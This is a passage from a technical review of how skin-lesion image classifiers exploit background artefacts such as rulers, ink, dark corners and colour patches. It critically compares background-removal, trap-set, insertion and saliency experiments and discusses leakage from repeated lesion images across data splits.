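The 2020 rerun suggests that the background contains cues that are useful when the lesion is hidden. These cues may add much less when the lesion is visible, because a network might already get the same information from the lesion. To check this, researchers can remove the background instead of the lesion, train a new network on these lesion-only images and compare it with one trained on whole images. Like any retraining test, this measures how useful the background is in a dataset, not how much an existing network relies on it.

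### Averaging the background with the lesion in view

Bissoto, Valle and Avila also ran this version in 2020, leaving the lesion untouched and replacing everything outside its mask with the average training image.

| AUC (%) | Real background | Averaged background | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on ISIC | 86.3 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.2 | −4.8 |
| Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | 83.5 ± 0.9 | 77.1 ± 1.3 | −6.4 |

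A loss of 4.8 points within ISIC looks small next to the large-box result, where a network scored 21 points above chance with the lesion hidden. One possible reason is that the background and the lesion provide overlapping information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network can identify 80 of 100 melanomas from the lesion alone, and that 60 of the 100 have a ruler next to them, while no nevus does. A network that saw only the rulers would find those 60. If all 60 are among the 80 that the first network can already identify, the rulers add nothing. If rulers are equally common next to the melanomas it identifies and the 20 it misses, 12 of those 20 have a ruler, and the network can identify 92 by using both cues.

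But the small loss doesn't prove redundancy, because AUC points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, adding an independent cue with an AUC of 71.1% on its own would raise an AUC of 81.5% to only 85.4%, a gain of 3.9 points. The real background added more than that, 4.8 points.

Calculating backwards from the losses on ISIC and on the Atlas gives an AUC of 73% to 74% for the background as an independent cue. The same calculation gave 67% to 72% for the covered images. On this scale, the background's contribution hardly changes once the lesion is covered, although Bissoto, Valle and Avila concluded from the raw losses that it becomes much more important. Because the calculation assumes that the cues are independent, it can't rule out redundancy between them. It shows only that the results can be explained without redundancy.

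Removing the background lowered scores on the Atlas as well. As with the large-box scores, either a shared bias or real medical information could explain this, but the replacement itself may also have contributed to the drop. SegAN's masks probably cut off parts of some Atlas lesions, and the replacement surrounded every Atlas lesion with average ISIC skin.

### When the artefacts point the wrong way

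Bissoto, Valle and Avila also built what they call trap sets. In these, the seven artefacts have strong links to the diagnosis, but the links in the test images are the reverse of those in the training images. A network that learns "ruler means melanoma" will therefore get the test images wrong. They trained networks on the trap images and tested them on both the trap test set and the Atlas:

| AUC (%) | Trap test set | Atlas |
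|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, real background | 52.6 ± 1.8 | 78.5 ± 1.6 |
| Inception-v4, averaged background | 55.8 ± 2.4 | 72.4 ± 1.2 |
| ResNet-18, real background | 44.7 ± 1.5 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| ResNet-18, averaged background | 62.4 ± 3.3 | 70.5 ± 1.0 |

ResNet-18 scored below chance on the trap test set, which suggests that it followed the artefacts even with the lesion in view. Averaging the background raised its score by almost 18 points. Inception-v4 gained only about 3 points, and neither network matched its Atlas score. Bissoto, Valle and Avila point out that hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion, so changing the background does not remove them.

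On the Atlas, the same treatment lowered both scores. So the background hurt performance when the researchers had made its cues misleading and helped when they hadn't. The trap sets exaggerate the artefacts on purpose, so results on them don't measure how much a network uses those artefacts in ordinary data.

### Black backgrounds and cropping

Other researchers blacked out the skin around the lesion instead of averaging it. Mahbod and colleagues used 2,150 images from the 2017 ISIC challenge for training and 600, including 117 melanomas, for testing. They trained a separate EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, for each version of the images. Nunnari and colleagues did much the same in 2021 with VGG16 and the 7,818 melanomas and nevi in HAM10000. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the images serves once as the test set.

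Both teams blacked out the skin in full-frame images and in images cropped to the lesion's bounding rectangle. These are the melanoma AUCs:

| Study, and source of the test masks | Full frame, skin visible → black | Cropped, skin visible → black |
|---|---|---|
| Mahbod and colleagues, experts | 87.2% → 82.5% | 86.4% → 87.5% |
| Mahbod and colleagues, network | 87.2% → 79.0% | 87.1% → 85.0% |
| Nunnari and colleagues, network | 94.4% → 93.6% | 96.1% → 91.5% |

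Mahbod and colleagues concluded that removing all background information significantly worsens classification. When the background was removed without cropping the image, the drop had a p-value of 0.02 with expert masks and 0.0003 with predicted ones. Cropping to the lesion and blacking out the rest removes just as much skin, but with expert masks these images scored as well as whole images. Cropping enlarges the lesion, so the finer detail may have made up for the lost skin. Their conclusion therefore holds only for removing the background without cropping.

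Their best version cropped each image to a rectangle 1.4 times the lesion's width and height, which kept some of the surrounding skin. The melanoma AUC rose to 89.4%, but this was not significantly better than with whole images (p = 0.09). For seborrheic keratoses, the same crop raised the AUC from 95.1% to 96.7% (p = 0.02).

Nunnari and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Blacking out the skin lowered performance by less than a point in full-frame images but by 4.6 points in cropped ones. They noticed that attention maps for nevi tended to highlight healthy skin, and proposed that a network needs an "area of alternative attention" when it finds no sign of melanoma. If they are right, skin could improve a network's performance without containing any information about the diagnosis.

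A more ordinary explanation is that the masks were inaccurate. The team's segmentation network worked at only 160 × 160 pixels, and any part of a lesion that it missed was blacked out along with the skin. The same mistake does much less harm when the mask is only used to crop the image, because everything inside the rectangle stays visible. Results from Mahbod and colleagues support this explanation, since predicted masks did worse than expert ones when the skin was blacked out, but not when the masks only determined where to crop.

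Nunnari and colleagues also blacked out the skin in full-frame images from two smaller datasets, and the AUC didn't fall in either. On 900 images from the 2016 ISIC challenge, specificity fell from 89.8% to 86.0% and sensitivity rose from 41.6% to 50.9%, mostly because the networks had become more likely to call a lesion melanoma. The other dataset had only 170 images, too few to detect a modest effect. Donde trained a network on lesion-only images before whole ones and got an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.743 without the extra step.

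### Removing only the edge of the photograph

The large-box networks received only the outer part of each image, so Nunnari and colleagues also tested removing roughly that part. In their 2021 paper, blacking out the outer 30% of each HAM10000 image lowered the AUC from 94.4% to 94.0%, which was not a significant change. They concluded that cues at the image border don't affect performance when the lesion is fully visible.

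This conclusion is too strong. An independent cue that scores 71.1% alone would add only about 1 point to a network that already scores 94.0%. The AUC varied by about that much between folds, so the test could easily have missed a real contribution.

A year earlier, Nunnari and colleagues had reported a significant drop on the same dataset, from 94.8% to 93.7%, and taken it to confirm a bias at the border. But their network did best after about 90 passes through the training set with whole images and about 40 with every altered version, including the cropped one, so the runs may have differed in more than the images.

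### Tests on other hospitals' images

Most of these experiments used the same collection for training and testing, where a shortcut looks as useful as a real sign of disease. Maron and colleagues also tested on images from other collections, which made up 488 of their 688 test images. For both HAM10000 and ISIC 2017, they compared their whole-image ResNet-50 networks with ones trained on lesion-only images, training each kind five times. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

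| Test images | Trained on HAM10000, whole → lesion-only | Trained on ISIC 2017, whole → lesion-only |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training images | 89.4% → 87.6% | 80.0% → 77.1% |
| The other training collection | 58.9% → 61.0% | 76.5% → 74.1% |
| PH2 (Portugal) | 63.2% → 84.4% | 83.7% → 86.4% |
| Two German hospitals | 75.7% → 71.1% | 74.6% → 68.7% |

Removing the background slightly lowered performance within each collection, and for the HAM10000 networks it raised the average over all outside images from 57.6% to 69.9%. A shortcut could produce this pattern, but nearly all of the gain came from PH2, the dataset with the black corners, where these networks' AUC rose only from 89.4% to 92.8%. They already ranked the whole PH2 images well, and their main error had been scoring too many nevi above the threshold.

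On the German images, lesion-only networks did worse regardless of which collection they were trained on. Maron and colleagues suspected that poor masks were the cause, but had no reference masks to check them against.

PH2 does have masks by a dermatologist. When Maron and colleagues used them instead of the automatic masks, the balanced accuracy of the lesion-only ISIC networks fell from 86.4% to 76.1%. They suggested that the classifiers had adapted to details of the automatic masks, such as smooth edges or the amount of skin left around the lesion. A drop of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of losing important background information, although the background was missing both times.

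### Real information in the surrounding skin

The background could also contain medically relevant cues. The evidence is best for actinic keratoses, the sun-induced growths in HAM10000. *AΚtransU-Net* (2025), a paper on detecting them in clinical photographs, explains that these growths often occur alongside less visible changes in the surrounding skin.

Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler (2020) report in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that a network was much better than experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, and that its attention maps had more weight outside the lesion for this diagnosis than for others. This led them to suspect that doctors concentrate on the lesion and miss the sun damage around it, so they taught medical students to look for it. The share of these lesions that the 189 students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. This is good evidence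 that the background can contain a legitimate sign, because people could use it too once they were taught it. It doesn't show that the same sign helps to tell a melanoma from a nevus.

The evidence for other signs is thinner:

- **Contrast with the patient's own skin.** The evidence that Mahbod and colleagues cite for this comes from work by Celebi and colleagues on detecting blue-whitish veils and related structures, which is only one step towards a diagnosis.
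- **Redness and blood vessels.** Maron and colleagues mention that more blood vessels in the surrounding skin are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer. They didn't test whether their networks used them.
- **Pigment beyond the border.** If this mattered much, a slightly larger mask should help. Nunnari and colleagues enlarged theirs by a factor of 1.1, and the full-frame AUC went from 93.6% to 93.5%. Mahbod and colleagues cite an experiment by Burdick and colleagues in which a wider border raised accuracy from 57.3% to 69.3%, but it had only 75 test images.

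Mahbod and colleagues also cite a study that classified lesions from the surrounding skin alone, with an AUC of 77.4%. That study is the 2019 experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence for a medical interpretation of the same result.

Some recent work keeps the surrounding skin on purpose. Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, first trained a large network on whole images together with lesion-only copies. They then trained a smaller network, which saw only whole images, to imitate the large one's predictions, its attention and the way it related lesion features to those of the surrounding skin. They measured balanced accuracy over seven diagnoses:

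| Training method | HAM10000 | ISIC 2018 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion region only, predicted masks | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Lesion region only, reference masks | 65.7% | Not tested |
| Whole images | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| Whole images, imitating the large network | 76.4% | 72.2% |

Rahi and colleagues name contrast, redness and surrounding pigmentation as useful context, but they didn't test these separately, and the whole images also contained every artefact. The best network had 95.6% of its attention inside the lesion mask, compared with 72.0% for the ordinary one. Its advantage may have come from using the lesion better, and is therefore weak evidence that the skin itself is informative.

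### Why a drop doesn't prove a shortcut

When a score falls after the background goes, the network may have lost a shortcut or a legitimate sign. It may also have lost part of the lesion to a bad mask, or coped badly with the fill. A few further comparisons would help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The mask cuts into the lesion | Widen the mask by a few pixels | Most of the score returns while rulers and corners are still hidden |
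| The fill disturbs the network | Train and test with several fills | The size of the drop depends heavily on the fill |
| The network needs skin tone for contrast | Fill the background with the patient's own average skin colour | The score recovers without any detail in the skin |
| The background contains a shortcut | Test on images from other hospitals, with equally good masks | The drop disappears or becomes a gain |
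| The skin contains a medical sign | Compare diagnoses and hospitals | The drop persists elsewhere and is largest for the diagnoses that the sign accompanies |

None of these is decisive. For example, a patient's average skin colour also reflects the camera and lighting, and the same shortcut can work across hospitals if they all put rulers next to suspicious lesions.

A small drop in performance isn't reassuring either. Removing the background reduced the performance of Maron and colleagues' HAM10000 networks only slightly on images from the same collection, even though the black corners in PH2 images seemed to mislead the whole-image versions badly.

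## Finding out which non-lesion cue is used

Covering the lesion and removing the background both test everything outside the lesion at once, so they can show that the background helps to predict the diagnosis, but not whether the useful part is a ruler, a pen mark or the way a camera renders colour.

The 2019 experiment did not show which non-lesion cue the networks used, although several papers cite it as though it had. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) write in *CAMEO* that it implicated rulers, ink, hair and frame borders, and Nauta and colleagues credit it with showing that classifiers rely on colour patches. The networks could have used any of these artefacts or none of them, and the cover itself probably supplied part of the score. The 2020 follow-up did not isolate the effect of ink on a diagnosis, but *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek,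 Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that networks rely on ink.

Researchers have used four kinds of test to identify the cue:

| Test | Input | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact labels | Photographs marked by hand for each artefact | Compare the marks with the diagnoses, or train a network to detect the artefact | Whether the cue is available |
| Trap set | The same marked photographs | Reverse the link between artefact and diagnosis in the test set | Whether a network follows artefacts that predict the label well |
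| Insertion or removal | A trained network and its test images | Add or erase one artefact | How much the prediction changes |
| Saliency map | A trained network and one image | Score each area by its contribution to the prediction | A heat map |

### Labelling and detecting artefacts

Bissoto, Valle and Avila marked seven artefacts by hand. These correlate only modestly with malignancy, so the researchers mainly suspected invisible differences in equipment, but they also thought a network might combine several weak cues into a strong one.

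Several weak cues together can predict the diagnosis better than any one of them alone. Suppose that each of the seven artefacts appears in 40% of melanomas and 25% of benign lesions, independently of the others (these numbers are invented). If a fifth of the lesions are melanomas, each artefact has a correlation of only about 0.13 with the diagnosis. The presence of one artefact gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.25)/2 = 0.575, but counting the artefacts in each image gives 0.72. Real artefacts are unlikely to be independent, and some may be more common in benign lesions. Since the hand-made labels are public, a researcher could fit a small statistical model to them and measure how well the seven artefacts together predict melanoma.

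Bissoto, Valle and Avila also checked whether networks can detect the artefacts. They trained a separate Inception-v4 for each one on ISIC images, first with whole images and then with 90% of the pixels hidden. These are the AUCs for detecting the artefact, not the disease:

| AUC (%) | ISIC, whole | ISIC, 90% hidden | Atlas, whole | Atlas, 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 95.6 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 92.7 |
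| Hair | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.0 | 71.4 |
| Gel borders | 93.4 | 79.6 | None present | None present |
| Gel bubbles | 85.3 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 63.3 |
| Rulers | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Ink | 97.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 50.1 |
| Colour patches | 98.2 | 97.9 | None present | None present |

Within ISIC, networks can detect every artefact fairly well from a tenth of the image, so a large cover doesn't prevent a network from using them. The large-box network from 2019 scored 71.5% on Atlas, but a network trained specifically to find ink did no better than guessing on heavily covered Atlas images, and the ruler detector did only slightly better. Neither artefact therefore explains the 71.5% well, although the 2019 covers left more of the image visible. Dark corners are a better candidate. Their detector improved when most of the image was hidden, perhaps because the cover removed dark lesions that the detector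 would have confused with corners. But a network that can detect an artefact doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis.

### Trap sets

In the trap sets described earlier, where the test images reverse the links between artefacts and diagnoses, Inception-v4 and ResNet-18 scored near or below chance. Both had scored very highly on the validation images, but those had the same links as the training images, so ordinary validation did not reveal this weakness.

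The collapse doesn't show which artefacts the classifier relies on, because the trap sets change the links between all seven artefacts and the diagnosis. A more informative trap set would reverse the link for one artefact and balance the other six across the diagnoses, although 2,594 images may be too few for this.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila then tried to make the networks ignore the artefacts. They gave each network seven extra outputs, one per artefact, and trained the shared layers so that these outputs would fail to detect them. ResNet-18's score then rose from 44.7% to 51.4% on the trap test set, which is still close to guessing, and from 72.2% to 76.0% on the Atlas. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) object that the researchers never tried the seven outputs separately, so some may have helped while others made the network worse.

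### Inserting and removing colour patches

Insertion and removal tests use an existing network and leave the lesion in view. Nauta and colleagues ran the clearest example in dermoscopy. They trained VGG16 on ISIC images in which colour patches occur only next to benign lesions, then edited the test images in two ways:

1. They cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, leaving out images where the patch overlapped the lesion. This gave 361 malignant images.
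2. They erased the patches from benign images and filled the gaps with skin generated by an inpainting network.

The average change in the network's output is

(1/n) Σ |p(xᵢ′) − p(xᵢ)|

where xᵢ is the original image, xᵢ′ is the edited one and p is the predicted probability of the correct class. It was 0.46 for inserting a patch and 0.27 for removing one. The researchers also trained a second VGG16 on images from which they had erased the patches. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly:

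| Test images | Original network | Retrained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unedited | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with a patch, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign with a patch, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Pasting a patch into the 361 images changed the original network's classification from malignant to benign in 69.5% of them. These images made up 78% of the melanomas and other cancers that the network had previously classified correctly.

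Two controls support the conclusion that the patch itself caused the large drops. When Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with generated skin instead of a patch, the large drops disappeared, so they weren't caused by losing what the patch had covered. They also filled random areas in images that had never contained a patch. Sensitivity fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%, and specificity rose from 53.7% to 55.9%.

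The retrained network's training images had no patches, yet inserting a patch still changed its prediction for 33.5% of the malignant images. Nauta and colleagues suspect this happened because the patches were unfamiliar. If so, a change after insertion doesn't by itself prove that a network has learned a shortcut. The difference between the two networks (69.5% versus 33.5%) is better evidence, since they had the same design but differed in whether their training images contained patches.

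Results on the benign images suggest that the networks use other cues besides the patches. The original network correctly classified 78.8% of the benign images whose patch had been erased, compared with 53.7% of those that never had one. The gap was even larger for the retrained network. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur next to lesions that are more obviously benign. The patched images may also share a camera or clinic that a network can recognise without the patch.

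This method only works for artefacts that researchers can see and outline. It can't remove a slight difference in sharpness or colour that nobody has noticed.

### Ink and rulers

Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how surgical ink affects a network's classifications. As Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei describe it, the test set had real photographs of 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, each taken with and without ink. The ink greatly reduced the network's specificity and also lowered its AUC. Cropping out the ink helped, but an experienced dermatologist had to do it to avoid losing important parts of the image. A later study by Winkler found a similar bias from rulers.

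Because each lesion appears in both conditions, differences between lesions can't explain the result. However, the network and its training data were proprietary, so outside researchers can't check how closely ink was linked to melanoma in the training images.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the same 130 pairs to test an EfficientNet-B3 they had trained on ISIC images. To bias it, they deleted benign images with ink from the training set and added many altered copies of malignant ones with ink. They made a similar training set for rulers and tested the resulting model by superimposing rulers on the plain photographs.

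| AUC | Plain images | With the artefact | With the artefact, after the best debiasing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.957 |
| Rulers | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.958 |

The test set has 23 malignant and 107 benign lesions, which make 2,461 malignant-benign pairs. Adding ink to every image raised the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 25 to about 241. This effect is large, but the researchers had skewed the training data to produce it, so it can't be used to estimate how much an ordinary ISIC network relies on ink or rulers.

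### Dark corners

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, studied dark corners by keeping them out of the training set. They trained an InceptionResNetV2 network on 5,512 images without corners and tested it on 4,124 images with them, half of them melanomas. They then used Telea's inpainting method to fill in the corners of the test images. In a separate experiment, they trained a new network on images with realistic artificial corners. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

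| Size of the real corners | Trained without corners | Same network, corners filled in | Trained with artificial corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of the image | 90%, 26% | 87%, 27% | 81%, 35% |
| Small | 86%, 32% | 86%, 30% | 85%, 35% |
| Medium | 91%, 24% | 88%, 30% | 75%, 53% |
| Large | 99%, 1% | 72%, 50% | 39%, 80% |

The first network classified almost every image with large dark corners as melanoma. It can't have learned this from a link between dark corners and melanoma, because its training images had no dark corners. It more likely responded to a large dark area as it would to a dark lesion. An artefact can therefore cause misclassifications even if it isn't a shortcut in the training data.

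Corners don't explain all the errors. The network's accuracy was 82% on validation images but only 58% on test images whose corners took up less than 1% of the picture, so the test images must have differed from the training images in other ways too.

The results for large corners don't fit well with Pewton and colleagues' conclusion that training with artificial corners taught the network to ignore them. Specificity rose from 1% to 80%, but sensitivity fell from 99% to 39% and the AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.63. The network had mostly changed from calling too many lesions melanoma to calling too few.

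Pewton and colleagues also describe a study by Sies and colleagues in which small and medium black corners hardly affected the performance of a commercial, market-approved network, but large ones significantly reduced its specificity. This fits the earlier PH2 result, in which cropping out black corners made networks classify fewer lesions as melanoma.

### Changing the whole background

Some researchers have replaced larger parts of the background. Attia and Mukherjee kept 150 lesions from HAM10000 fixed and repainted the surrounding skin in six synthetic tones. The prediction of a standard EfficientNet-B4 changed for 19.8% of the image and tone combinations. In one case, darkening the skin raised the predicted probability of melanoma for a benign lesion from 0.46 to 0.90.

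The edits were imprecise, however, because the lesion masks came from saliency maps and had an average Jaccard index of only 0.42 against reference masks. Some edits probably painted over part of the lesion or left some of the original skin. Changing the skin tone also changes the contrast between lesion and skin, and that contrast may be medically useful. When Attia and Mukherjee trained another network on repainted images, the share of changed answers fell to 5.4%. Training with random backgrounds that didn't look like skin improved accuracy on repainted images just as much, so the benefit didn't depend on realistic skin tones.

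Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) did a smaller test in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, using images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital. These images had a white background, while those from other sources had a black one, and the networks were less accurate on them than on images from any other source. They changed the white to black in 16 images and measured entropy, which is highest when a network gives both diagnoses a probability of 50% and zero when it is certain. When the networks classified lesions as malignant or non-malignant, entropy fell with all five methods of estimating uncertainty, by 0.07 to 0.22 from starting values of 0.22 to 0.59. In a second task with five diagnoses, it fell with four methods and rose slightly with the other.

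Koole and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive. With 16 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by about 6 points, so they didn't report accuracy. They also point out that the edit changed the lighting and contrast around the lesion. Lower entropy means that a network is more confident, not that it is more often correct.

They also noticed a possible shortcut involving measurement markers but didn't measure its effect. Nearly all of the non-malignant images with very low entropy contained a marker, as if the networks had learned to associate markers with harmless lesions. Nauta and colleagues had seen the opposite in a few images, where painting over a ruler lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. If both observations hold up, similar artefacts can be associated with different diagnoses in different collections.

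### Dots and body parts in multimodal models

Janizek and colleagues looked for shortcuts in OpenFlamingo, a family of large multimodal models, which take text and images as input and produce text. Their method doesn't require researchers to guess the artefact in advance:

1. A separate model scores how well each of about 20,000 words matches each image.
2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activations that goes with a higher score.
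3. The researchers calculate how much a small step in that direction changes the probability of the answer "malignant".
4. They look at the images that match the most influential words and work out what those images have in common.

Two of the most influential words were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin), but the matching images mostly showed blue or purple pen marks. To test this, the researchers added four purple dots to images of skin. The dots made "malignant" more likely on darker skin whether or not the prompt included labelled examples, but on lighter skin only when it didn't. In a second experiment, showing a face or scalp instead of plain skin made "malignant" less likely.

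We can't conclude much about dermoscopy classifiers from these results, because the model's task was to judge ordinary clinical photographs and the skin images used to test it came from an image generator. None of those images contained a lesion, so the experiment shows that dots can change the model's answer when there is nothing to diagnose, but not that they would do so when a melanoma is visible. Janizek and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses, since the words may not match what the model responds to. The method also failed to detect when a model relied on an object's position, and it can't be used on commercial models whose internal calculations are inaccessible.

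### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an attribution map, usually shown as a heat map over the image. Donde compared three ways of making one:

- Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the prediction to find which features in the network's last convolutional layer had the most influence, then projects them back onto the image as a coarse map.
- Sobol' changes different regions of the image in many combinations and calculates how much of the variation in the output comes from each region.
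- RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives each pixel a high score if the prediction tends to be strong when that pixel is visible.

Donde made Grad-CAM, Sobol' and RISE maps for the same 40 images, 20 of them melanomas, using an Inception-v3 network trained on whole images. The same person judged every map by eye. Grad-CAM put the attention off the lesion in 17 images, RISE in 11 and Sobol' in 4. The network and the images were identical, so the differences come from the methods. A researcher who used only one method would therefore reach a conclusion about how often the network ignored the lesion that depended on the method chosen.

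Donde mainly wanted to find out whether networks that focus more on the lesion also classify better. Donde first compared three architectures on ISIC 2019. The best F1 scores were 0.661 for ResNet50, 0.716 for BEiT v2 and 0.718 for Inception-v3. Donde then trained Inception-v3 in several ways, using lesion-only images with a white background to encourage it to focus on the lesion. A separate experiment used YOLO, which locates objects as well as classifying them.

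| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images only | 90.22% | 81.0% | 68.7% | 0.743 |
| YOLO, on HAM10000 | 85.13% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.348 |
| Lesion-only images, then whole images | 90.19% | 83.1% | 65.7% | 0.734 |
| Mixture, 50% whole images | 87.12% | 83.8% | 45.3% | 0.588 |
| Mixture, 75% whole images | 90.19% | 88.0% | 59.7% | 0.711 |
| Mixture, 90% whole images | 90.31% | 84.5% | 65.0% | 0.734 |
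| Whole images, then mixture with 50% whole | 90.78% | 86.8% | 55.0% | 0.673 |
| Whole images, then mixture with 75% whole | 91.87% | 85.3% | 71.9% | 0.780 |
| Whole images, then mixture with 90% whole | 91.09% | 94.0% | 51.2% | 0.663 |

Only one of the seven runs with lesion-only images beat the network trained on whole images alone. Donde argues that this network did better because it focused more on the lesion. The maps for the 20 melanomas don't clearly support that:

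| Network | Recall | Melanomas with attention off the lesion: Grad-CAM, Sobol', RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images only | 68.7% | 9, 0, 1 |
| Lesion-only images, then whole images | 65.7% | 12, 1, 2 |
| Whole images, then mixture with 75% whole | 71.9% | 10, 0, 3 |

Donde attributes the second network's lower recall to its having more maps off the lesion. But the third network also had more such maps than the first, and its recall went up. Donde gives more weight to the increase in maps fully on the lesion, from 4 to 7 with Grad-CAM and from 10 to 15 with Sobol', although with RISE they fell from 13 to 12. With three networks and differences of a few images, these counts can't establish a relationship between map location and recall. Donde acknowledges that 40 images is a small sample and that judging maps by eye is subjective.

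Even with better ratings, a map would still show where a network responds, not what it responds to. If a map highlights the lesion, the network might be using its colour, its size or a hair lying across it. Janizek and colleagues add that some cues, such as the overall brightness of an image, have no particular location. Sobol' and RISE also alter or hide parts of the image, so missingness bias can affect them. Bissoto, Valle and Avila tried saliency maps in 2020 and gave up on them, partly because the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse.

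The maps can also be unstable. When Attia and Mukherjee added invisible noise to 3,000 training images, the Grad-CAM maps for 24.8% of them changed substantially.

Heat maps don't always match a network's behaviour. In the skin-tone experiment, the network that changed its classification less often when the background changed had a smaller share of its attention on the lesion in unedited images (44%, compared with 55% for the ordinary network). Pewton and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a network trained on artificial corners with hard edges. In their example with large corners, the heat map moved almost entirely to the centre of the image, yet the network still classified 87% of the benign lesions with large corners as melanoma.

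Saliency maps are more useful for choosing what to test next. If a map highlights a ruler, a researcher can paint over the ruler, paint over a similar area of plain skin as a control, and compare how much the prediction changes in each case.

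## Data splits, repeated images and image source

A ruler or a pen mark can help a network classify patients who are not in the training set. Even without such cues, a network can score well on images with the lesion covered if the test set shares lesions or patients with the training set, or if the images come from hospitals with very different proportions of melanomas.

### Repeated images

Doctors often photograph a lesion more than once, from another angle, at another magnification or at a later visit. Splitting the photographs at random can therefore put one picture of a lesion in the training set and another in the test set. Masking the lesion doesn't solve this, because both pictures still show the same hairs, freckles and skin tone, and the masks have similar shapes. A network can memorise that skin with its label during training and reproduce the label at test time, which doesn't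 help it classify a new patient's lesion.

Repeats are common in most of the large datasets:

| Training or full set | Images | Distinct lesions |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | 7,470 |
| BCN20000 (Barcelona) | 18,946 | 5,583 |
| ISIC 2019, images with a lesion identifier | 23,247 | 11,848 |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 | 32,701 |

In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found that 1,956 lesions in HAM10000 have at least two photographs, and that these photographs make up 45% of the images. If a researcher puts a random 80% of the images in the training set, about 39% of the test images will show a lesion that also appears in the training set. In DermaMNIST, a popular version shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, 641 lesions were in both the training and the test set. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that 765 lesions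 were in more than one subset of another existing split.

A little recall goes a long way. Suppose that a network recognises a share q of the test images, equally for both diagnoses, and gives them the right label with complete confidence. If it scores the others at random, then

AUC = 1 − (1 − q)² / 2

With q = 0.24, the AUC is 0.71, the same as the large-box score within ISIC in 2019. To reach that AUC on HAM10000, a network would need to recognise only about three in five of the test images that have a partner.

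The 2019 experiment used a different set of 2,594 ISIC images. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) lists it among only 5 of 35 papers that mention removing duplicates. But that analysis doesn't count several views of one lesion as duplicates, so the classifier could still have memorized some ISIC test lesions from other views in the training set. Memorization can't explain why the large-box score held up on the Atlas, which is a separate collection.

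Merging the yearly ISIC sets also produces exact duplicates. Cassidy and colleagues removed 14,310 of 71,372 training files, including all 10,015 from 2018, which ISIC had released again in later years. Some copies have different file names, and one photograph is in both the training and the test set of 2017 under two names. The 2019 set also contains 2,074 files marked as downsampled, most of them copies of images in other years' sets. A search for only identical files would miss these copies.

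### How much repeats raise the score

Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, measured how much repeated images inflate accuracy, using unmodified HAM10000 images with seven diagnoses. When they kept all photographs of a lesion in the same split, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.5% for ResNet-18 and from 89.9% to 85.0% for EfficientNet-B0. Pınar and colleagues cite a smaller inflation of 1 to 3 points.

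Neither figure comes from covered images. Covering the lesion could make the effect larger, because a network that can't learn from the lesion is more likely to memorise the skin. A large box could instead make the effect smaller, because it leaves little skin to recognise.

A difference in accuracy between two splits can also have causes other than leakage. Abhishek and colleagues corrected DermaMNIST by moving lesions photographed more than once into the training set, and ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, although removing a leak should lower it. The correction also enlarged the training set and took many of these lesions out of the test set, where they may have been harder than average to classify.

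*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) gives the same warning about brain scans and also describes an experiment that keeps the test set fixed and changes only the source of the training patients. In dermoscopy, a researcher could train one network on other photographs of the test lesions and a second on the same number of photographs of new lesions with the same diagnoses. The difference between their AUCs on the same covered test images would measure recall of the test lesions fairly directly.

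### Splitting by lesion and by patient

The usual remedy is a grouped split:

1. Remove exact and resized copies.
2. Put all images of a patient in one group. Where there is no patient identifier, group by lesion, as in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026).
3. Assign whole groups to the training, validation or test set, keeping the share of each diagnosis roughly equal.
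4. Check that no group appears in more than one set.

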